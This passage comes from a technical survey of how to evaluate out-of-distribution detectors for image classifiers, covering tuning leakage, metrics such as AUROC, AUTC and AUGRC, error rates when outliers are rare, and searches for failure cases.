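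It also gained little over VarRatio, which was 0.27 points lower on ImageNet and 0.10 points higher on CIFAR-100. The result doesn't show that the validation images are safe for larger fits. OpenOOD has a similar problem with outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had the highest near-OOD AUROC, 88.3%, but several methods that don't use outlier images beat its far-OOD AUROC of 81.4%. OpenOOD attributes this to the similarity between the training outliers and TinyImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets, even though their classes don't overlap.

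### Why class identity matters more than parameters

Lee and Kang found that inflation depends mainly on whether the detector can identify which known classes an image resembles. For example, suppose a network knows cats, dogs and trucks, and a familiar image is at distance 1 from its own class and 15 from each of the other two. The tuning dataset contains wolves and the test dataset contains buses.

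| Image | Distance to cats | Distance to dogs | Distance to trucks | Distances in order of size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar dog | 15 | 1 | 15 | 1, 15, 15 |
| Wolf | 10 | 6 | 15 | 6, 10, 15 |
| Bus | 10 | 15 | 6 | 6, 10, 15 |

A linear fit to the unsorted distances of wolves will tend to flag images that are close to dogs and far from trucks. This doesn't help detect buses, which are close to trucks and far from dogs. Sorting the distances first removes the information about which class is nearest. Wolves and buses then have the same sorted distances, so a rule that rejects wolves because their smallest distance is 6 instead of 1 also rejects buses.

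Lee and Kang ran this comparison with the distances to all the known classes. Inflation on ImageNet was 8.3 points with unsorted distances and 3.1 with sorted ones. On CIFAR-100 it was 16.8 points unsorted and 6.8 sorted. Inflation was higher with unsorted distances on all 17 networks, although both versions used the same distances and the same number of weights.

The number of parameters mattered much less than whether the distances were sorted. With the 13 summary scores as input, going from a linear fit with 13 parameters to a neural network with 540,000 raised the inflation on ImageNet from 1.9 to 3.6 points. When Lee and Kang kept 13 parameters but switched from 13 random combinations of the sorted distances to 13 of the unsorted ones, inflation rose from 2.3 to 11.5 points.

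For linear fits, they also derived a formula for the effect. Let $\Delta_t$ be the arrow from the average familiar input to the average input from OOD dataset $t$, with its length measured relative to the spread of the data. The best linear score for dataset $t$ follows this arrow and separates the two averages by $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert$ standard deviations. A score fitted to the other datasets follows their average arrow instead. If the angle between the two arrows is $\theta_t$, the separation is only $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t$, so the loss is

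$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t).$$

With 13 inputs on ImageNet, the summary scores had an average length of 1.61 and an average cosine of 0.891, which gives a calculated loss of about 0.18. Random combinations of the features had a shorter length, 0.55, but their lower cosine, 0.403, gives a larger loss of 0.33. The measured losses were 0.17 and 0.41. Adding more inputs mostly makes the arrow longer, while revealing class identity makes the arrows for different datasets point in different directions.

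Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's ranking of the losses had a correlation of 0.973 with the measured ranking. A developer with several OOD datasets can therefore use the formula to estimate the risk from the tuning images alone.

Sometimes a detector only needs to recognise one particular source of unfamiliar images. If a factory knows that wood pellets are the only foreign objects that reach its almond sorter, a detector fitted to wood pellets may be enough. Its AUROC on new pellets is then the relevant result, but it is weak evidence of how well the detector would reject glass.

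### Tuning without OOD images

One way to avoid fitting a detector to an OOD dataset is to tune it without one. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) remove some of the known classes, retrain the network on the rest, and treat images from the removed classes as unfamiliar. They repeat this with different classes removed, choose the settings that work best on average, and apply them to the original network.

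They compared this with tuning on random noise and on adversarial images. The choice greatly affected PLF, a detector that reshapes the features and has seven settings. On a CIFAR-100 network, its AUROC for detecting handwritten digits was 51.8% after tuning on noise, 76.6% after tuning on adversarial images and 78.7% after tuning on removed classes. The nearest-neighbour score has only one setting, and its results on the CIFAR networks hardly changed.

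Tuning with removed classes often gave results close to those from tuning with OpenOOD's images, but not always. PLF's far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet was 91.9% with removed classes and 95.3% with OpenOOD's images. Part of this gap may arise because OpenOOD's tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the three far-OOD test sets.

The method takes a lot of computation. Mondal and colleagues trained networks on 50 different divisions of the CIFAR-10 classes. It also did not work well for setting MahaVar's constant. When Lee and Kang tried it on CIFAR-100, the chosen value varied about tenfold between divisions, and the resulting detector did worse than VarRatio.

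### Holding out whole sources

A team that has OOD images from several sources can tune a detector as follows.

1. Test a score that needs no OOD tuning, such as confidence or Mahalanobis++. A tuned detector is worth using only if it does better on sources that played no part in its tuning.
2. Group the unfamiliar images by anything a detector might learn to recognise. In the wildlife survey, all the foxes should be in one group, even if they come from different cameras. Photographs downloaded from one website should also stay together.
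3. Set aside several whole groups for the final test.
4. For each remaining group in turn, tune the detector on the others and test it on that group. Compare the average and the worst result with those of the untuned score. Choosing between detectors is also a form of tuning, so make that choice here.
5. For any fit with more than one constant, also tune on half of each group and test on the other half. If these results are much better than those from step 4, the detector is relying on the identity of the group.
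6. Tune the chosen detector on all the remaining groups and test it once on those set aside. If the team then changes the detector because of the result, it needs new groups for another final test.

Suppose an untuned score has an average AUROC of 84% in the survey. Tuning one constant raises this to 87% on new images from the tuning groups and 86% on held-out groups. A linear fit to the features gives 97% on new images from the tuning groups but only 79% on held-out groups. The survey should use the constant because it does better on groups that weren't used for tuning.

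Tuning on many different sources helps. In Lee and Kang's experiment with unsorted distances, inflation fell from 13.7 points with one tuning dataset to 8.3 with four on ImageNet, and from 25.9 with one to 16.8 with five on CIFAR-100. Inflation was still falling when they ran out of datasets, so they could not say how many would be enough. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) likewise found that choosing settings for several test conditions at once reduced the leak.

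Someone chose the subjects and prepared the images in a held-out dataset too, so it may resemble the other benchmarks more than the images the network will see in use. Researchers have also reported results on the same few datasets for years. Even a score with no constants to tune may be fitted to those datasets, if its designers tried several formulas and kept the one that did best. Holding out a dataset during tuning can't undo that choice, so the final test should include images from where the network will be used.

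## Turning scores into error rates

The final test gives an AUROC and an FPR95, but users need to know how many wrong answers the detector will let through and how many good images it will reject. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while FPR95 measures it only at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Neither depends on how common OOD images are, and both average over all the kinds of OOD image in the test.

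### The threshold in use

Spratling tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using confidence as the detection score. The system rejected 74.6% of images from unknown classes at a threshold that accepted 95% of the correctly classified test images, but only 39.0% at a threshold that accepted 99%. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, was between 89% and 96% on the three sets of unknown classes.

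Before their study of label errors, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) objected in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that researchers often set a separate threshold for each OOD set, although a system in use has only one. This happens when FPR95 counts OOD images as positive, because the threshold must then catch 95% of one particular OOD set. If ID images are counted as positive instead, the threshold depends only on them and stays the same for every OOD set.

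They compared two detectors for CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP. ODIN is the softened confidence score described earlier. SNGP is a network with distance-preserving features and an output layer that approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its training data. The table shows the share of OOD images accepted at two thresholds. The first accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, and the second balances the two kinds of error on CIFAR-100, the validation set.

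| Detector and OOD images | AUROC | OOD accepted, threshold from CIFAR-10 | OOD accepted, threshold from CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ODIN, TinyImageNet | 99.1% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| ODIN, LSUN (scenes) | 97.9% | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| ODIN, house numbers | 89.9% | 50.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, TinyImageNet | 97.4% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| SNGP, LSUN (scenes) | 99.1% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| SNGP, house numbers | 99.1% | 5.0% | 0.8% |

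The CIFAR-100 threshold lets through far fewer OOD images, but it also rejects 19.6% of CIFAR-10 images with ODIN and 16.2% with SNGP.

To measure how much the choice of threshold matters, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). Suppose detection scores run from 0 to 1. For each threshold $t$, let $R(t)$ be the share of ID images rejected and $A(t)$ the share of OOD images accepted. Then

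$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \bigl(R(t)+A(t)\bigr)\,dt,$$

and lower is better. They illustrate it with two imaginary detectors. One has an AUROC of 99.0% and an AUTC of 27.1%, and the other has an AUROC of 98.5% and an AUTC of 20.9%. The first ranks images slightly better, but the second puts more distance between the two groups, so the threshold can move further before errors become common. In a more extreme pair, both detectors have a perfect AUROC of 100%, but their AUTCs are 5.2% and 42.7%. A perfect AUROC guarantees only that at least one threshold makes no errors, and the range of such thresholds may be very narrow.

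AUTC is simpler than it looks. The area under $R$ is 1 minus the average score of ID images, and the area under $A$ is the average score of OOD images, so

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - m_{\text{ID}} + m_{\text{OOD}}}{2},$$

where $m_{\text{ID}}$ and $m_{\text{OOD}}$ are the two averages. In the first pair of detectors, the averages are 0.46 apart for the one with the higher AUROC and 0.58 apart for the other.

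Rescaling the scores changes AUTC, a weakness that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. If every ID image scores 0.6 and every OOD image 0.4, AUTC is 40%. Stretching the scores to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers it to 10%, although the detector separates the same images. Stretching doesn't help if the developer sets the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, because the threshold moves with the scores. AUTC is therefore most useful when someone has to pick a threshold on a fixed scale, and a plot of $R$ and $A$ against the threshold is more informative than the single number. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also recommend reporting both error rates at one threshold, chosen without using the final OOD images.

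That threshold may still produce a different error rate in use. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that detectors calibrated on familiar training data wrongly flagged familiar test data 1.94 times as often as intended. At that ratio, an intended rate of 5% would become 9.7%. The developer should therefore set the threshold on familiar images that the network did not train on, then measure the acceptance rate on other such images.

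### When unfamiliar images are rare

Suppose a system receives 100,000 images, of which 1% are OOD. Its detector has an FPR95 of 64.4%, the lowest that Rozumnyi and colleagues obtained with a conventional classifier on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The detector rejects 5% of the 99,000 ID images, or 4,950. Of the 1,000 OOD images, it accepts 644 and rejects 356. Only 6.7% of the 5,306 rejected images are therefore OOD. OOD images make up 0.68% of the accepted images, compared with 1% of all the images received.

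The same detector gives very different results when OOD images are more or less common.

| OOD share of incoming images | Rejections that are correct | OOD share of accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 6.7% | 0.68% |
| 10% | 44.2% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 87.7% | 40.4% |

Even a detector with an FPR95 of 0% would reject 4,950 familiar images along with all 1,000 OOD images in the example, so only 16.8% of its rejections would be correct. When OOD images are this rare, a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar images may be too strict.

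The share of rejections that are correct is called precision. If a share $\pi$ of incoming images are OOD, and the detector rejects a share $d$ of OOD images and a share $r$ of ID images, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)r}.$$

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies this formula to detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, 57% of one detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble whose false-alarm rate is 9.4 times as high. The paper's main results suggest the opposite ranking.

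Counting errors can also mislead, because a missed OOD image may do much more harm than an unnecessary rejection. In the example with 1% OOD images, the detector makes 5,594 errors, while accepting every image would produce only 1,000. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes OOD detection as a trade-off between misses and unnecessary rejections, each weighted by the harm it does. The detector stops 356 OOD images but also rejects 4,950 good ones, so it is worth using at this threshold only if a miss does at least 14 times as much harm as an unnecessary rejection.

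Some papers report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which combines precision with the share of OOD images caught. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on OOD detection in graphs, recommends it because AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD examples are rare. But AUPR depends on the ratio of OOD to ID images in the test. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, notes that a large number of OOD images tends to raise AUPR when OOD is the positive class and lower it when ID is. An AUPR from a test with equal numbers of each therefore doesn't reliably show how a detector will perform where only 1% of images are OOD. It is safer to measure $d$ and $r$ separately and calculate precision for the share of OOD images expected in use.

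### Averages that hide a failure

Suppose a test has ten unknown classes with equal numbers of images. The detector misses 5% of the images in nine classes and 95% in the tenth. Its average miss rate is

$$\frac{9\times 5\% + 95\%}{10} = 14\%.$$

No class has a miss rate near 14%. If the tenth class makes up 80% of the OOD images in deployment, the overall miss rate will be 77%. The nine easy classes may also keep AUROC high enough that nobody investigates.

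*In or Out?* recommends reporting results separately for each class, which makes such failures visible. In some applications, mistakes on certain classes are especially serious. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports the miss rate for these critical classes separately, because the overall error rate can stay low while the system misses most cases of a rare disease.

Images can also be missing from the average. In object detection, where a network draws a box around each object it finds, researchers often compute AUROC and FPR95 only from the boxes, so an unfamiliar object that the network misses is not scored. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network trained on driving scenes drew no boxes at all in 59% of the images in one OOD set. The paper proposes also measuring how many unknown objects the system finds and how many it mistakes for known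 ones. In its tests, unknown objects that resembled known ones were easier to locate but also easier to confuse with them.

### Error rates among accepted answers

If the aim is to catch wrong answers whatever their cause, the tester needs to know how many answers the system accepts and how many of those are wrong. Three quantities describe this at a given threshold:

- Coverage is the share of all predictions that the system accepts.
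- Selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong.
- Generalized risk is the share of all predictions that are both accepted and wrong.

If a system accepts 80 of 100 predictions and four of those are wrong, its coverage is 80%, its selective risk is 5% and its generalized risk is 4%.

Researchers often summarise performance by averaging selective risk over all levels of coverage, which gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Jaeger and colleagues used this average error rate to compare confidence scores. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. They propose averaging generalized risk instead, which gives the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC).

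For example, suppose a system ranks four predictions by confidence and only the second is wrong. The four possible cut-offs accept the top one, two, three or four predictions. The selective risks are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.271. The generalized risks are 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which average 0.188.

| Place of the error | AURC | AUGRC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First (most confident) | 0.521 | 0.2500 |
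| Second | 0.271 | 0.1875 |
| Third | 0.146 | 0.1250 |
| Fourth | 0.063 | 0.0625 |

Moving the error from fourth to third place raises AURC by 0.083, but moving it from second to first raises it by 0.25. Either move raises AUGRC by 0.0625. AURC's imbalance grows with the number of predictions. With 10,000 predictions, an error in first place adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle of the ranking, but twice as much to AUGRC.

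Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image collections. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which three scores ranked highest on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, one method had a better AURC than another that was more accurate and ranked its answers better. The better method made 446 errors, and only four were among its most confident 27% of predictions, but those four greatly increased its AURC. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the method's higher AURC was partly due to faults in the test labels.

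Selective risk is still the right measure at a fixed threshold, because users want to know how often an accepted answer is wrong. Averaging it over thresholds that accept only a few predictions is a problem because a single error can dominate the result.

AUGRC also has a direct relationship to accuracy and ranking. Let $a$ be the network's accuracy and $\text{AUROC}_f$ the probability that a random right answer ranks above a random wrong one. Then

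$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

A network with 90% accuracy and an $\text{AUROC}_f$ of 90% has an AUGRC of 0.014. One with 80% accuracy and an $\text{AUROC}_f$ of 95% has an AUGRC of 0.028. The second is better at ranking its answers, but it makes so many more errors that more of them go undetected.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that the formula also means AUGRC adds nothing when two scores use the same classifier. Their accuracy is equal, so AUGRC ranks them in the same order as $\text{AUROC}_f$. AUGRC is more useful for comparing different networks, or methods that change how a network trains.

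Researchers still use different measures. Shin and Kim mainly use excess AURC, which is AURC minus the lowest value possible at the network's accuracy, and also report AUGRC. Traub and colleagues object that excess AURC still depends on accuracy and overweights confident errors. The choice of measure made little difference to Shin and Kim's main result, since CANARY matched or beat confidence in only three fewer tests by AUROC than by excess AURC.

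On small test sets, the way AUGRC is calculated also matters. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) joins the points of the generalized risk curve with straight lines instead of averaging over the cut-offs. This lowers AUGRC by the error rate divided by twice the number of predictions. The difference is 0.031 in the four-prediction example, but only 0.000005 for 10,000 predictions with 10% errors. It can change which of two nearly tied networks has the lower AUGRC if their error rates differ. When several predictions have the same score, the paper averages over their possible orders.

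A method with a good average can still do poorly at the threshold in use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* notes that a method can do best at 50% to 70% coverage and have the better overall area, yet do worse at 80%. If the system must answer 80% of cases, methods should be compared by their results at 80% coverage.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) shows one way to choose a threshold for a target error rate. The experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and aimed for at most 5% errors among accepted answers. A threshold qualified only if a statistical upper limit on its error rate, calculated from separate labelled images, was no higher than 5%. With 1,000 of these labelled images and entropy as the score, the system accepted 84.8% of test images and misclassified 2.05% of the accepted images.

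The measured error was well below 5% because the upper limit allowed for chance across 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. With only 250 labelled images, two of the five scores had no threshold that qualified. The guarantee applies only to images from the same source as the labelled ones. Gogulapati tested only one training run and no shifted images.

### One measure for every kind of image

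AUROC and FPR95 for OOD detection also don't measure whether accepted images get the right label, so, as Spratling points out, a classifier could score highly on them even if it labelled every accepted image at random. He therefore adopts Zhu and colleagues' rule, which counts accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one as an error. He calls the share of correct decisions the detection accuracy rate.

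Spratling applies one threshold to five kinds of image: ordinary test images, corrupted images, adversarial images, images of unknown classes and meaningless patterns. He averages over the five kinds instead of over datasets, so adding datasets of one kind doesn't give that kind more weight. The table shows five networks designed to resist corruption or attack.

| Network and training set | Ordinary | Corrupted | Adversarial | Unknown classes | Meaningless | Mean |
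| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet70-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 88.7% | 82.8% | 73.5% | 48.5% | 77.4% |
| WideResNet18-2, CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 86.6% | 40.8% | 71.3% | 68.6% | 72.3% |
| WideResNet70-16, CIFAR-100 | 80.4% | 72.7% | 64.0% | 42.9% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-100 | 76.0% | 72.3% | 58.9% | 34.2% | 60.1% | 60.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet-1k | 79.8% | 79.3% | 76.1% | 46.7% | 99.0% | 76.2% |

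No network Spratling tested had a mean above 77.4%. A network can do well on a test of one kind of robustness and still have a severe weakness in another. The CIFAR-100 WideResNet led a public ranking for resistance to one type of attack, but it made the wrong decision on 94% of meaningless images. XCiT-L12 was ninth in that ranking but had the highest mean of the CIFAR-100 networks in this part of the study.

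The mean is flawed too, because it gives attacks and meaningless patterns as much weight as ordinary photographs. The first CIFAR-10 network in the table beats the second by five points on the mean. But if 95% of the images in use were ordinary and 5% showed unknown classes, the second would make slightly more correct decisions, 93.0% against 92.5%. A tester should weight the five results by how often each kind of image is likely to occur and how much harm a mistake would do.

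The measure also counts a rejected wrong answer the same as an accepted right one. A network that answers 60% of images correctly and rejects the other 40%, which it would have got wrong, scores 100%, while one that answers every image and gets 95% right scores only 95%, even though it classifies far more images correctly. Coverage should therefore appear beside the detection accuracy rate.

### What a test report should contain

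A test report should state the threshold, the images used to set it, and the results at that threshold on new images. It should also specify which version of FPR95 it uses. AUROC and AUGRC can help compare detectors, but they cannot replace the error rates at the chosen threshold.

For the wildlife survey, with ten unlisted species in the test, a summary might look like this. The numbers are invented.

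| Measurement | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Listed species accepted | 93% (the threshold was set for 95%) |
| Wrong labels among accepted photographs of listed species | 4% |
| Unlisted species accepted, average | 14% |
| Unlisted species accepted, worst species | 95% (moose, 100 photographs) |
| Photographs rejected per 10,000, if 1% show unlisted species | 779, of which 86 show unlisted species |
| Photographs rejected per 10,000, if 5% show unlisted species | 1,095, of which 430 show unlisted species |

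The last two rows show how much work the biologists would have and how often they would find something new. The survey team may not know how common unlisted species are, so it should calculate both figures for several plausible values.

When there are many classes, one may do badly by chance. Suppose a detector truly misses 14% of images in each of 64 classes, and the test has 50 images per class. The worst class would typically show a miss rate of about 26%. A miss rate of 95% is far too high to be due to chance, but if the worst class is only moderately worse than the others, the tester should collect new images of it and measure again.

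## Trying to falsify the claim that the network can be trusted

Error rates measure how a system performs on images that someone chose in advance, so they can miss failures on images that nobody thought to include. A tester can also assume that the system has a serious fault and search for an image that exposes it.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that scientists should test a claim by trying to refute it. If a cat-or-dog network rejects 1,000 photographs of aeroplanes, it may still accept the next one, but a single accepted photograph refutes the claim that it rejects them all. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, added the idea of severe testing, in which passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have found a flaw had there been one.

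*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) applies both ideas to algorithms that make predictions about people. An admissions algorithm, for instance, should predict an applicant's success better than it predicts their race or gender. The test assumes that the algorithm fails to do this, and the algorithm passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. In one example, an algorithm passed for gender but not for race. Passing is evidence against this flaw, because an algorithm that had it would rarely pass. The result for race is inconclusive, since the algorithm may have the flaw or the test may have been too weak to rule it out.

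### A claim that a test can refute

Nobody can refute the claim that a network "is reliable on unfamiliar images", because after any failure someone can reply that the image was too strange or the failure too rare. A testable claim states beforehand which images count and how high a failure rate would refute it. For the wildlife survey, the claim might read as follows.

| Part of the claim or test | Example |
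| --- | --- |
| Domain | Photographs from the survey's cameras that show mammals missing from its list |
| Error | The system accepts such a photograph |
| Threshold | 0.72, fixed before the test using listed species |
| Failures allowed | At most 2% of the photographs |
| Search effort | 300 randomly chosen photographs, each of a different animal |

If the true rate is 2%, the system will accept about six of the 300 photographs, and it will accept 12 or more only about 2% of the time. The people running the survey could therefore decide in advance that 12 or more acceptances refute the claim.

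A pass is stronger evidence against some acceptance rates than others. If the system accepts 5% of such photographs, the test will refute the claim about four times in five, so a pass is fair evidence against a rate that high. If the system accepts 3%, the claim is still false, but the test will refute it only about one time in five, so a pass is very weak evidence against that rate.

Other claims allow no exceptions, such as "the system rejects every photograph of a moose, even after we change its brightness by up to 30%". One accepted moose photograph refutes this claim, so the tester doesn't need a random sample and can search wherever failure seems most likely. Any description of the search effort then has to include the search method, since trying 10,000 random brightness changes is a different test from trying 10,000 chosen to find a failure.

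### Plausible outliers

An ordinary OOD test set is a fixed collection of images, and a detector may fail on slight variations of them. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, searched for such variations. Their familiar images came from CIFAR-10, and the outliers were house numbers and faces. They varied the outliers by moving, rotating and stretching them, by changing their colours, and by generating new ones with StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on the outliers. Each of these three kinds of variation has only a few settings to adjust (five, four and 64, respectively), which makes a search practical.

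1. Pick settings at random, produce the image and compute its detection score.
2. Change the settings slightly and score the new image.
3. If the new image looks more familiar to the detector, move to it. If it looks less familiar, move to it anyway with a probability that shrinks as the loss grows. A loss of one standard deviation, for example, gets a probability of $e^{-1}$, or 37%.
4. After 2,000 steps, keep the most familiar-looking image found along the way.

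Yoon and colleagues ran this search 5,000 times for each detector and kind of variation. The occasional backward step matters because a search that only ever improves can get stuck. When they tried one that adjusted a single setting at a time, it stopped at images on which the detector did only slightly worse than on neighbouring ones, and it missed much worse failures elsewhere.

The table shows AUROCs for house numbers. CSI combines several scores on features learned without labels. GOOD, the Guaranteed OOD Detector, has a mathematical guarantee against small pixel changes, explained below. For comparison, Yoon and colleagues also separately searched pixel changes of up to 1% of the brightness range.

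| Detector | Unmodified | Small pixel changes | Moved or rotated | Recoloured | Generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 56.6% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| SNGP | 99.4% | 9.6% | 76.1% | 89.2% | 48.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 58.1% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| GOOD | 94.3% | 71.4% | 56.5% | 66.4% | 51.5% |

The first four detectors perform almost identically on the unmodified images but very differently after the search. The ranking also depends on the type of outlier. CSI was easily the best on generated house numbers but scored 48.4% on generated faces, below several other detectors.

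These AUROCs measure how bad the worst cases are, because each search kept only the worst image it found. They do not estimate how often a detector would fail on house numbers in use. Three of the 11 main detectors rated at least one generated house number as more familiar than all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. CSI rated its worst generated image as less familiar than 6,866 of them, but would still accept it at a threshold that accepts 95% of the test images. At that threshold, every detector would have accepted at least one unmodified house number. A claim that allows no exceptions would therefore have failed on the ordinary test set, even for a detector with an AUROC of 99.8%.

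The images that fooled the detectors suggested why they failed. The Mahalanobis detector classified pink and cyan images as familiar with high confidence, and another detector consistently accepted photographs of blond women. Detectors of similar design often shared failures, while outlier exposure and CSI, which work differently, each caught the other's worst cases. Running both might therefore help, although a new search could look for images that fool both.

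### Changes to a scene

A tester can build a three-dimensional scene and change what is in it, instead of altering a finished picture. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) did this with computer models of aeroplanes, buses and ten other kinds of object. The rendering software calculates how each pixel changes as an object turns or changes shape, so the tester can work out which small change to the scene will do most to make the network wrong.

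The accuracy of the target network, an older convolutional network called VGG-16, fell from 98.6% on the original scenes to 48.5% after the most effective of three guided searches. Turning the objects at random by up to 43 degrees lowered accuracy to 58.2%, and spacing the turns evenly over the same range lowered it further than any guided search did. Simple sampling is therefore worth trying before more complicated methods.

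The damage also differed so much between classes that testing only aeroplanes would have revealed almost none of it. With random turns of at most 17 degrees, accuracy on aeroplanes was still 96.9%, but accuracy on buses fell from 96.9% to 4.0%.

All of these objects belonged to known classes, so the failures were wrong labels under covariate shift. Whether a wrong label does any harm depends on the rest of the system. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) examined this with a simulated car that brakes automatically for a stationary vehicle ahead. The car relies on radar within 30 metres and on a camera and an image classifier beyond that. They tried to refute the claim that the car never hits the vehicle.

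1. They simulated many combinations of speed and distance with a perfect classifier, to find those in which the car stops in time.
2. They repeated the simulations with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. They kept the combinations that were safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the wrong one. Only there can the classifier's answer decide whether the car crashes.
4. They varied the position, distance and brightness of the vehicle in the camera picture, and looked for pictures in this region that the real classifier got wrong.
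5. They put those errors back into the full simulation to see whether the car crashed.

The classifier was AlexNet, which tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road. At 25 miles per hour, such an error led to a collision at 40 metres, but at 45 metres the car stopped in time. At 27 miles per hour and 45 metres, the car crashed. When the vehicle was at the side of the road instead, AlexNet recognised it and the car stopped.

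They also tested a newer network, Inception-v3, and found an isolated error among correct classifications. The vehicle in the misclassified image was less than five metres away, where the car uses only radar, so the error made no difference. In a second simulator, a small network for detecting cows on the road classified 95% of its validation images correctly, yet most of the misclassified pictures they tried led to a collision.

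An error count would treat all these mistakes alike. Simulating the whole system shows which ones matter, and it narrows the search because the tester can ignore images where the classifier's answer doesn't affect the outcome. However, the result depends on the simulator's accuracy. A collision in simulation is a strong reason to test the same situation with a real camera, but the absence of a collision is weaker evidence that the system is safe.

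### Asking people to find the failures

The searches described so far cover only the variations that someone built into a generator or a scene, but people can think of others. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, paid workers to find web pages that classifiers for hate speech and adult content got wrong. These were web pages rather than photographs, but the errors are hard to find for the same reason as errors on rare unfamiliar images. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those, an inspector who reads pages at random will go through about 20,000 to find one miss.

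The payment scheme took several attempts. At first, workers had to wait up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so Attenberg and colleagues showed them the classifier's answer immediately. Workers then submitted mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easier to find than harmful pages it had missed, so the researchers made each kind of error a separate task. In the final version, the reward rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents.

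In the standard check used for comparison, inspectors read pages drawn evenly from all levels of classifier confidence. For hate speech, 27% of the pages workers submitted were classifier errors, compared with 9% of the pages in the standard check. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors workers found were pages the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence, whereas the standard check mostly found errors the classifier had been unsure about. The errors workers found also had enough in common for a new model to learn them, so they were probably gaps in what the classifier had learned rather than isolated oddities.

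The same approach works for images. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public challenge that rewarded people for finding photographs that leading classifiers mislabelled.

If a large pool of unlabelled images is available, an algorithm can choose which ones a person should check. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, tested this on a fault they had introduced deliberately. They trained classifiers on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so that colour alone separated the two classes. They then looked for dogs of other colours among the images that a classifier had confidently labelled "cat".

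Their method first sorts those images into groups with similar features and similar confidence. It checks one image from each group and then returns most often to groups that have produced many errors or that it has rarely checked. In their example, it soon moved away from a group of white cats, where the label was right, and kept returning to white chihuahuas and brown dogs. When it could check only one fifth of the images, it did better than picking images at random, picking those least like the training data, or picking those with the lowest confidence.

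This only works if errors cluster and the features reveal the clusters, as Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't find failures that are missing from the pool, whereas a worker searching the web can. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two. Its method learns simple rules that approximate when a model is confident, then builds the workers' task around them.

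### Inputs that nobody would meet by accident

The most direct search changes the input one small piece at a time and keeps each change that raises the network's confidence. In *Can AI Detect Life?*, Gupta and Adami (2026) used this method on a classifier meant to stand in for a detector of extraterrestrial life. Other researchers had reported accuracies near 98% for models that tell biological from non-biological chemical samples, and Gupta and Adami wanted to know whether such accuracy would hold for samples unlike any on Earth.

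Their classifier sorted short computer programs, rather than images or chemicals, by whether they could copy themselves. Each program was a string of nine instructions from a set of 26. An earlier exhaustive search had found all 36,171 self-copying programs among the 5.43 trillion possible strings of that length, so there is no dispute about whether a counterexample is genuine.

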